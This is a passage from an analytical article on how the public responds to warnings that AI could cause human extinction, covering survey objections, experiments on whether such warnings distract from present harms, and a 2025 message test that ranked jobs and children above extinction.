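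Older people were more likely than younger people to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4% vs. 19.1%). This is weaker evidence, because a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 21 if age made no difference. Comparing eight themes across three characteristics, such as age, sex and race, would produce about one such result by chance. Moss and his colleagues found few other differences between groups, but they had too few comments to detect even some fairly large ones.

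### How likely, and how soon

People who denied that AI would cause extinction often gave no reason, so it is hard to know how to persuade them. But some of them were worried about other harms. One thought governments that used AI against their own people were a much greater danger. A message about severe harm might persuade such people when one about extinction doesn't, though it would no longer make the signatories' claim.

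The word "extinction" doesn't put everyone off. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a later poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, respondents rated extinction as one of the top reasons not to develop advanced AI. But the pollsters supplied the reasons, so respondents may not have thought of extinction on their own.

How many people dismiss the risk of extinction from AI also depends on how the question is asked. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 66% of adults thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". In June, when people had to give a percentage, only 13% chose zero. Opinion probably didn't change that much in two months, so many people who call something "not at all likely" would apparently still give it a chance of 1% or more.

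The "not yet" objection is easier to argue against. People who raised it mostly judged AI by what it could do in 2023. One couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. Another recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Both observations could be accurate, but they justify waiting only if there will be enough time to act once AI does become dangerous.

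Rethink Priorities found it striking that so many people treated AI's current limits as reason enough not to worry now, although some may have had further reasons they didn't write down. A message could address this objection by explaining how long it takes to negotiate a treaty or develop a safety test, without having to claim that dangerous AI is close. Progress in AI may also have weakened the objection, since someone who judged AI by Siri in 2023 now has newer products to judge it by.

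### AI as a tool

At most 14% of those who disagreed with the statement said that AI would stay under human control, wasn't capable of causing such harm or lacked the physical body needed to cause it. They mostly thought of AI as a tool that does nothing until someone uses it. One person asked why nobody could just switch off the computer. Another reasoned that companies must fully control their AI because most had managed to filter out illegal and sexual content.

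These are factual claims, so people can answer them with arguments. Developers train a modern AI system on data rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They then test what it does, and the results sometimes surprise them. A system also doesn't need emotions to pursue a goal. A chess program has none, and it still beats human players.

But nobody knows whether such corrections would reduce opposition. Rethink Priorities suggests the objections may come from something deeper than missing facts, such as a general difficulty in thinking of AI as an agent. The AI Impacts polls fit this explanation, since arguments about AI as a new kind of agent raised people's estimates less than arguments about people misusing technology. Changing the wording could avoid the dispute, because people who think of AI as a tool can still accept a warning that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe.

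Some people in the "control" group meant that AI would be safe as long as governments regulated it. They counted as opponents of the statement, but many who signed it also wanted regulation.

The idea that AI is a tool was still common two years later, at least in Australia. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 20% of the explanations people gave for why AI solves more problems than it creates were that it is a neutral tool or that the responsibility lies with its users.

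The comments about benefits are harder to classify. Some people thought the benefits outweighed the dangers, some thought AI might help humanity survive, and one disliked the "fearful/pessimistic approach". Another comment lists eight advantages of AI so smoothly that a chatbot may well have written it, which is a risk of paying people online for written answers.

### Who signed it

The list of themes does not include distrust of the signatories' motives, which is surprising because some signatories ran AI companies and so had a commercial motive. The closest comment was that "these people" watch too many science fiction films, which is a criticism of their judgement more than their honesty. Many respondents may not have thought about who signed the statement, though, because the survey question was about the sentence itself. If people do distrust a speaker, changing the speaker may help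 more than improving the argument.

One reader of the study suspected that people take their views from others like themselves, and that AI warnings persuade fewer people because most of those who give them are "nerdy white men". Moss replied that the available evidence suggested otherwise, since women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support regulation and a pause. But that evidence is indirect, because women might have been even more worried if they had heard the warnings from other women. Moss said an experiment that varied the speaker would be fairly simple to run.

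### Stated reasons and real ones

Answering an objection helps only if the objection is what stops the person from agreeing. Rethink Priorities warns that the comments may be rationalisations, which people produce to explain a reaction whose cause they don't know. Someone might find the statement faintly absurd, look for a reason, and notice that it mentions nuclear war. The most common objection may therefore be common partly because of the statement's wording. People may also have several reasons for disagreeing, each of which would be enough on its own. Someone who accepts that AI is as urgent as climate change may then object that people could always switch it off.

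Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning half the participants to read the full statement and half to read it without the comparison. If 26% rejected the full version and 17% the shorter one, the comparison would account for about a third of the disagreement. If 25% rejected the shorter one, most of the people who cited nuclear war would probably have found another reason to reject it. Rethink Priorities proposed tests of this kind and tests of messages that leave out extinction or correct misconceptions.

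The figure for science fiction, 2.9%, is probably also a minimum, because the coders counted only explicit mentions. The study put comments that called the danger "far-fetched" or a fairy tale in the "control" category. Other people may have had the same reaction but given a reason that sounded more considered. Some campaigners had worried a great deal about sounding like science fiction, and one reader was surprised that so few people raised it.

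People worried about AI have suggested psychological reasons why others dismiss the risk. They say some people are protecting their careers or calming their own anxiety. Others may be copying the people around them, unable to picture the catastrophe, or associating the warning with activists who annoy them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) adds that people avoid thinking about death. The paper also expresses doubt that the extinction statement increased interest in regulation, despite the attention it received.

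Nobody appears to have tested these explanations on people who rejected the statement. The written comments aren't enough to test them, because a person in denial is unlikely to say so. The health research behind Witte's model shows that people become defensive when a threat frightens them and they feel helpless, but it doesn't show that this is why a particular person disagreed. The explanation that people copy others would be easier to test, for example by telling a random half of participants that 59% of Americans agree with the statement.

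These explanations also assume that the people who dismiss the risk are wrong. Someone who ranked AI below nuclear war in June 2023 may have looked at the evidence and found nuclear war more worrying.

### Evidence since 2023

The percentages describe opinion in 2023, because no pollster appears to have asked Americans the same question again in 2025 or 2026 and collected their reasons. The closest successor is a Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 US adults, conducted between February and April 2025. It left out the statement, but about half the participants rated how much they agreed that AI poses significant danger. The average answer was 1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, and older adults agreed more than younger ones. The share of adults who worried about AI only a little or not at all fell from 68% in June 2023 to 56% in the 2025 survey.

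Roy Morgan found that the share of Australians who thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within two decades also rose slightly, from 20% in 2023 to 25% in October 2025.

Many people also saw other threats as likely causes of extinction. In YouGov's survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans could choose up to three likely causes from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

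Even people who think extinction is likely may put other problems first. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Lakshya Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. This is a strict test, since a voter could rank AI third and still care about it a great deal.

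## Whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms

Many of the people who rejected the extinction statement thought that other problems mattered more. Some researchers go further and say that talk of a speculative catastrophe does damage by drawing concern and regulation away from things AI already does, such as making biased decisions, spreading misinformation and replacing workers. If they are right, a campaign that alarms people about extinction could leave the public worse protected. In 2024 two political scientists tested whether extinction warnings make individuals less concerned about present harms, and found little sign of it. It is much harder to test whether the warnings distract newspapers, legislators and funders.

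### The objection

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that extinction warnings distract from present harms. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They argue that AI companies publish poor research about existential risk, which misdirects regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They cite the voluntary commitments that AI executives made when they met President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023. Hanna and Bender thought these commitments hinted at an apocalypse when they should have dealt with real harms.

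Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* describes two ways extinction warnings might distract from present harms. The idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. Doomsday talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves other people out. Both could happen without readers becoming less worried about bias. For example, ministers could take advice only from the heads of AI companies even if the public worried about every kind of harm.

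Lazar, Howard and Narayanan responded to the extinction statement the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that reckless or malicious people using AI could do whatever a rogue AI could, and much sooner. They also suspected that the rules industry leaders wanted would strengthen those leaders' power. They were willing to discuss extreme risks as long as these didn't dominate the conversation. Much of their argument would hold even if extinction warnings distracted nobody, because it concerns which risks deserve attention.

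Critics were still making this objection in autumn 2026. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI does harm and carries real risks, but argues that a decade of doomsday talk has mostly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each warning with more money. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) makes the objection in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and adds in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate.

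According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The paper itself argues that neither extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI could do to poorer countries. It mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before language models existed.

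### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. They ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. The samples were balanced by gender and ideology, which partly addresses the concern that people on Prolific lean left.

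Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

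Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

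The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would pass the usual test of significance (P < 0.05) by luck, so the researchers adjusted the P values in the last column for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
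| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
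| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.25 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point and nobody else moving. Nine of the ten changes in the table are increases, including all six that concern AI's capabilities, whereas ratings of present harms should have fallen if concern about AI were a fixed quantity. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, which suggests that one worry can reinforce another. But this effect was smaller in the third experiment and could have been chance.

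The exception, and the study's best evidence for distraction, is the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11. If the headlines had the same effect in both experiments, results this far apart would occur no more than about one time in 100, so something about the experiments may have differed. Half the people in the second experiment were British, and each person rated only one randomly chosen statement about present harms, whereas people in the third rated all of them. The average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points, which could easily be chance.

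Given the margins of error in the third and largest experiment, the headlines could have lowered average ratings of present harms, such as the impact of biased decisions, by up to about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but not by much more.

### What people's ratings can and can't show

In the third experiment, participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about the same. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. The three main questions don't quite show this, because none of them measured worry. Someone might be certain that employers will use biased hiring software within ten years, put the chance of catastrophe at 5%,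 and worry only about the catastrophe. The ten-year limit also lowers the score of anyone who expects a catastrophe in 2050.

The equal scores for impact are puzzling too, because few people would say that a biased hiring decision is as bad as the end of humanity. Participants may have found the catastrophes too far-fetched to picture, or given a high score to anything serious. Either way, the impact question is a weak measure of how much people care, and it also produced the only result suggesting that extinction warnings distract people from present harms.

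A critic could also reply that distraction depends on how people rank their concerns, so present harms can lose out even if nobody becomes less concerned about them. On the five-point question, the headlines raised ratings for catastrophe by 0.10 to 0.13 points more than ratings for present harms, which slightly narrowed the gap between the two. That change would matter to someone with time to write only one letter to a senator. However, Hoes and Gilardi report that bias, misinformation and job losses remained people's top priorities even after reading about existential threats.

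Demand effects could hide a small distraction effect. If demand effects led readers of the alarming headlines to rate every danger slightly higher, while the headlines made those readers slightly less concerned about bias, the two effects would cancel out in the ratings of bias.

The choice of control group matters more, because that group read nothing, while in real life an extinction story may replace another story. Suppose a newspaper has room for one article on AI and runs a warning about extinction instead of an investigation into facial recognition. Its readers are no less concerned about facial recognition than before, but they never learn what the investigation would have told them. To estimate that loss, a researcher would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms.

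The participants read a few sentences and answered straight away, so their answers also can't show the effect of months of coverage. Someone who hears about extinction every week might tire of the subject, or might start following smaller stories about AI that they used to skip. In the press release, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

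No other team appears to have repeated the experiments, and no later experiment appears to contradict them. The third experiment repeated parts of the first two, which gives the findings some support, but all three took place within a five-month period in 2024. Researchers have given less attention to how reading about a present harm affects people's concern about extinction, although some people who fear extinction complain that everyday harms draw attention away from their cause.

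### Newspapers, legislators and funders

Many of the critics were talking about institutions, so Hoes and Gilardi's results don't answer them directly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the objection about individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

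Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the argument about institutions in more detail in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The paper divides the argument into two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. The paper finds both steps poorly supported.

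Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings about extinction became much more common. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both, since it attracted investors and frightened people. This is more plausible than the idea that investors were mainly responding to the warnings, though it doesn't show that the warnings had no effect. Marcus claims that each warning brings in billions, but he also doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of better products.

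Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies gain much by frightening people. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that exaggerates them invites regulation. Companies also still have to deal with present harms that embarrass them. In 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called some of Gemini's biased and historically inaccurate images unacceptable, and the company took the image feature offline.

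The evidence on legislation is mixed. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked dangers from smaller ones. Politicians can therefore act on present harms while others warn of extinction, but they may have done more without those warnings. California's legislature, for example, could have spent the time it gave to the vetoed bill on something else.

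The UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit is a better example for the critics, since it emphasised existential risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits spend more time on global warming than on habitat loss. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, but it is less reassuring if governments then fail to discuss the other problems at home.

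Swoboda and colleagues add that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew, and that organisations working on these harms continued to receive funding. But interest in AI as a whole was growing quickly, so these harms could have received more attention but a smaller share of the total. Suppose a newspaper goes from 100 stories about AI a month to 300, and from 20 stories about bias to 40. Coverage of bias has doubled, but its share has dropped from 20% to 13%. Extinction warnings may have taken some of that lost share, or they may have helped persuade the editor to cover AI more.

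Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 response to the extinction statement, changed his mind about whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he said he had been wrong and had come to this view more than a year earlier. He didn't think the objection held for policy either. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

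Some conflicts would remain even if the two groups cooperated. Swoboda and colleagues concede that people worried about present harms could prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while people worried about extinction could consider it useless. A law that applied only once AI reached some future level of capability would not help someone who loses a job to AI this year. Audits and disclosure rules could help with both kinds of risk, so how much the two causes compete probably depends a good deal on what their supporters ask for.

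## Eighteen messages ranked by Americans in October 2025

In October 2025, researchers asked 1,063 US adults to compare 18 short messages about AI to find out which would be most likely to make people act. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest and messages about extinction ranked lowest, though a low-ranked message may still have an effect.

Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors reported the test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a joint paper by the Seismic Foundation, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. Trippenbach and his colleagues want the public to press governments for regulation and recommend starting with everyday harms, so a low score for messages about extinction supports their strategy. But they also want to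 prevent an AI catastrophe, so they had no obvious reason to hope that messages about one would fail.

### From choices to scores

The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each theme had three messages of similar length. One mental health message was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Some messages stated a risk, some appealed to what other people think, and some told a story.

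Each person answered 15 questions online. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the strongest and the weakest. The marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed this method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in the late 1980s.

Suppose Dana, the invented receptionist, compares just five messages. She answers five questions, each of which leaves out one message.

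| Message left out | Dana's strongest | Dana's weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Children | Inequality |
| Inequality | Children | Extinction |
| Weapons | Children | Extinction |
| Jobs | Children | Extinction |
| Children | Jobs | Extinction |

A message's score is the number of times Dana picked it as strongest minus the number of times she picked it as weakest, all divided by the number of times she saw it. She saw each message four times. The children message scores 4 ÷ 4, or +100%, and the jobs message scores 1 ÷ 4, or +25%. She never picked the weapons message as strongest or weakest, so it scores zero. The inequality message scores −25% and the extinction message −100%.

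Researchers then average the scores across people, or fit a statistical model for much the same purpose. In the American test, too, a score of zero meant people picked a message as strongest about as often as weakest.

MaxDiff makes people choose between messages they might rate equally on an ordinary scale. Dana might give all five messages four out of five, while her brother, who is harder to please, gives them all two. Their ratings don't show which message either of them thinks is best. Picking the strongest and weakest of four messages is also much easier than putting all 18 in order, and it shows which message the person finds stronger in five of the six possible pairs.

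The 1,063 respondents made almost 16,000 pairs of choices, and each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is enough to score each of the 18 fairly precisely. The sample came from five panel providers, and the researchers weighted it by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

### Jobs first, extinction last

| Theme | Overall result | Notable groups |
|---|---|---|
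| Jobs | Highest | Strong among over-65s with adult children |
| Children | Second | Strong among women and over-65s with adult children; second choice of people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Did best among Trump voters and the oldest groups |
| Inequality | More often weakest than strongest | Did relatively well at ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often weakest than strongest | Did relatively well at ages 35 to 44 |
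| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of six at ages 18 to 24 |

Extinction came last or second last in most groups and fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds, although Trippenbach and colleagues state in their abstract that it came last "across all demographics". A representative sample of this size would include only about 120 people aged 18 to 24, so the exception could be due to chance. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, the same age group was the most likely to disagree with the extinction statement, which is another reason not to assume that young adults are especially open to the subject.

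The news probably influenced the ranking. Participants in Seismic's focus groups repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots, as examples of the worst that AI could do. Trippenbach and colleagues also suspect that inflation helped the jobs messages and that worries about global security helped the weapons messages. The scores reflect American opinion on 20 and 21 October 2025, and views of AI have become more negative since then. For example, Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026.

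The message about the therapist scored so low that it pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. The other two messages in the theme averaged zero, so mental health would have scored above inequality without it. Readers may have found the sentence confusing, or they may have disliked hearing from an unnamed "me". Either way, its low score is weak evidence about whether they care about mental health.

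### What a low rank leaves open

MaxDiff scores measure only how persuasive each message is relative to the others. If Dana's brother put the five messages in the same order as she did, their scores would be identical, even if any of the messages would get her to write to her senator and none would get him to. If news about AI made all 18 messages twice as persuasive, the ranking wouldn't change.

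The extinction messages may therefore have persuaded many people, though fewer than the other messages did, or they may have persuaded nobody. Extinction messages seem to have some effect on belief, judging by Johanna's experiment and Kestin and Soares's survey of a Harvard audience, but Trippenbach and colleagues were trying to predict action.

However, they didn't measure action. Nobody in the test signed or sent anything, and people are often poor judges of what would make them do so. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe the task as picking the "most compelling" message, which may not be the one most likely to make someone act. For example, a message about jobs can be compelling because it's obviously true, even if there is nothing the reader can do about it.

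Seismic's focus groups give a reason to suspect this. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked politics to the threat to their own work. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This is a problem of efficacy in Witte's sense, because people who think they must manage a danger alone have little reason to contact a representative about it. The first-place ranking for jobs therefore looks less useful to a campaign, and a British trial in which jobs ranked lower adds to the doubt.

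Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than how it is presented. Their design partly supports this, since they tried to use the same tactics for every theme. But each theme had only three sentences, and the therapist message shows how much one sentence can matter. Interviewing 10,000 people instead of 1,063 wouldn't solve this, because they would all read the same three sentences about extinction. A better test would have several writers produce ten or more messages per theme. If extinction still came last, the wording would be a much less likely explanation.

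The scores of the three messages about children varied least, so their result is the least likely to depend on wording. Extinction also ranked below mental health, even though the mental health average included the therapist message, so the extinction messages must have done quite badly. Different wording might have done better.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology entrepreneur, looks for the same pattern in people's behaviour. In February 2026, about 300 people attended a London protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction. It was the group's largest protest so far. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was dropped.

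This comparison is weaker than it looks because signing a petition takes a minute, while attending a protest can take a day. The people in Pennsylvania were also trying to influence a local decision and had a good chance of winning, whereas the marchers in London wanted to change the direction of a global industry. The numbers might have been reversed if the petition had been against extinction and the march against the data centre.

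The best message for the public may also not be the best one for politicians. The same post credits ControlAI, a campaign group that warns about extinction, with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. It did this with a staff of three. A group that small may reasonably prefer to spend its time on parliamentarians, and the ranking offers little evidence about what would persuade them.

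### Three explanations for extinction's low score

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages might fail. All three come from research on other subjects.

Mortality avoidance is the tendency to push away thoughts of one's own death. The idea draws on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They proposed that people manage their fear of death by holding more tightly to the values of their culture. In a 1989 experiment, judges who had first written about their own death set an average bail of $455 in a prostitution case, compared with $50 for other judges. The evidence for the theory has since weakened, because a large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce another of its classic results. The bail experiment is also only indirect evidence about whether people ignore warnings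 about AI.

The ranking counts somewhat against this explanation. If reminders of death were enough to put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have done badly, but they came third, ahead of messages about inequality and mental health.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in 1975 that people who see the first few numbers of such a series greatly underestimate the later ones. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months. Someone who expects it to grow by 1 every six months, as it did in the first six, would predict 11 after five years. The correct answer is 1,024. People who make this mistake about AI may judge the danger by today's chatbots and expect next year's to be only slightly better. This would help explain the "not yet" objection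 to the extinction statement, but not why people who think the danger is close would prefer a message about jobs.

The self-reference effect is the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. In 1977 Timothy Rogers and his colleagues asked people questions about a list of adjectives, such as whether a word was long or whether it described them. People later remembered more of the words when they had been asked whether the words described them. Trippenbach and colleagues reason that parents can easily connect a message about children to their own lives but can't do the same with a message about humanity.

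That is plausible, but the original effect concerns memory, and people in the message test chose between sentences they could still see. Some of the results also fit this explanation poorly. People without children ranked the children messages second, and people over 65, many of whom have retired, responded strongly to the jobs messages. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren. But if concern for others counts as self-reference, it's hard to see why concern for humanity, which includes those grandchildren, wouldn't count too.

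None of these explanations is necessary if people don't believe that AI will cause extinction. One commenter on the forum post would join a movement about AI's visible harms but not one solely about extinction, because they think the arguments that AI will cause extinction are wrong and that such a movement would help AI companies with their marketing. Neither objection depends on avoiding the subject of death or misjudging growth. Rethink Priorities collected similar objections in 2023.

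The message test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each would put extinction near the bottom. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological effects apply to AI, and they call for controlled studies, which would be fairly easy to design. To test self-reference, researchers could randomly assign people to read that AI might kill "everyone on Earth" or "you and your family". To test growth bias, they could add a short explanation of doubling to one version of a message. They could also first ask people how likely extinction is, then see whether the extinction message still does badly among those who think it is likely.

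### Widespread worry, low priority

The paper also draws on an earlier survey by the same group, Seismic Foundation. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. When asked about particular effects of AI, 60% were worried about it replacing human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one.

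Yet people didn't think of AI as a major problem in its own right. A reader of *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a forum post about the results, points out that AI came last on the survey's list of today's problems. Trippenbach and colleagues think most people see AI as one of several forces that make life more pressured and less secure. Someone who worries about rent and wages may expect AI to make both worse without naming AI as a concern. The main argument for leading with jobs is that a message could start from a problem that already worries this person.

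However, the order of concerns isn't a reliable guide to which messages will work. More people worried about relationships than about jobs, but only by three percentage points, and the message test had no theme on relationships. The survey also found that people expected AI to help most with biosecurity and preventing pandemics, while many experts fear that AI will help someone create a dangerous virus. A reader suggested that people were thinking of better treatment in the next pandemic like COVID-19, not of engineered viruses. Messages about AI and biological weapons may therefore have to correct this expectation before they can alarm people.

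Trippenbach and colleagues find further evidence of low salience in Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but hardly changed during the AI Safety Summit that November. They peaked again in August 2025, when searches for "AI suicide" rose much more after news coverage of Raine's death. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are volatile and don't reliably predict whether people will mobilise. Tracking one phrase may also miss worried people who search for something else, such as "will AI kill us".

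AI's low priority may be changing. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* reported in April 2026 that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues among US voters but had risen more than any other in a year. In June, GZERO Media (2026) covered a 15-country poll in which AI ranked above immigration and energy security as a concern. A follow-up to Seismic's survey, published by Futurion (2026), found that people in Sweden were more pessimistic about AI than those in the original five countries, especially about unemployment. Health care was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help.

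### Did concern about loss of control fall by half?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also claims that Seismic found public concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings about extinction. This is probably a mistake. If it were true, it would be a striking failure for the people giving those warnings.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who had access to Seismic's data, describe concern about loss of control as steady at about 60%. The Seismic Foundation mentions no such fall in its press release, where the only 67% figure is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. A single survey in 2025 also couldn't show a fall over two years without comparison to an earlier survey that asked the same question.

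A fall of this size can easily appear by accident when reports count answers differently. *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, from Verasight, reports a summer 2025 poll of 1,509 US adults in which 31% were extremely concerned about losing human oversight, 27% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Someone could truthfully report concern as 85%, 58% or 31%, depending on which answers they counted. If one article counted "very" and "extremely" and another counted only "extremely", concern would seem to have dropped by almost half even though nobody had changed their mind.

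Stable concern is still disappointing for campaigners who have spent years trying to raise it. Trippenbach and colleagues use this stability to argue that extinction warnings haven't worked. But without a comparison group, we can't know whether concern would have fallen if nobody had given the warnings.

### Two groups that might act

To learn whom to approach, Seismic also showed people in the five countries fifteen pairs of opposed statements and asked them to place themselves on a scale between each pair. It combined answers that tended to go together, so that five similar questions about the economy, for example, wouldn't count five times. A clustering program then sorted people with similar answers into 20 groups. Seismic picked out five of these as most ready for civic action, and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two.

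The first group, Tech-Positive Urbanites, contains an estimated 20.2 million people, roughly 4% of adults in the five countries. Most have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones, and they use AI a lot. They are twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost all of their job, and they attend protests much more often than average. In focus groups, they connected AI with a wider loss of control over the economy, and one participant from Illinois complained that "tech bros" "just see dollar signs".

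The second group, the World Guardians, contains an estimated 31.2 million people, or roughly 7% of adults. They tend to be richer, slightly older and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions more than most. They feel their own jobs are fairly safe but are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. More than half worry about AI making decisions in war. A message about humanity's future might suit them better than one about their jobs, which would weaken the argument that warnings need a personal connection.

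The message test took place months after this survey, with a separate American sample, and the published results compare ages, parents and voters but not these groups. Trippenbach and colleagues infer from the two groups' worries, and from how often they take part in politics, that they would respond to messages about everyday harms. Someone who already signs many petitions may well sign one about AI, but might have signed it whatever the message said. A campaign could test whether the groups are useful by sending the same two messages to World Guardians and to a random sample, then checking whether the same message works better in both.

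### Whether everyday harms lead to wider rules

For people who mainly fear extinction, a successful campaign about jobs or chatbots is useful only if it leads to rules that also reduce that risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think this can happen, because anger over a teenager's death could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

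They admit that the process could also stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without helping to control more powerful systems. The campaign might even provoke a backlash if companies managed to portray it as a moral panic.

The forum post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped bring about a law that went well beyond her case, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. In 2025, California legislators passed a law on companion chatbots and, in the same session, another requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The two laws show that a legislature can address both kinds of harm at once, but they don't show that concern about chatbots led to the law on catastrophic risks.

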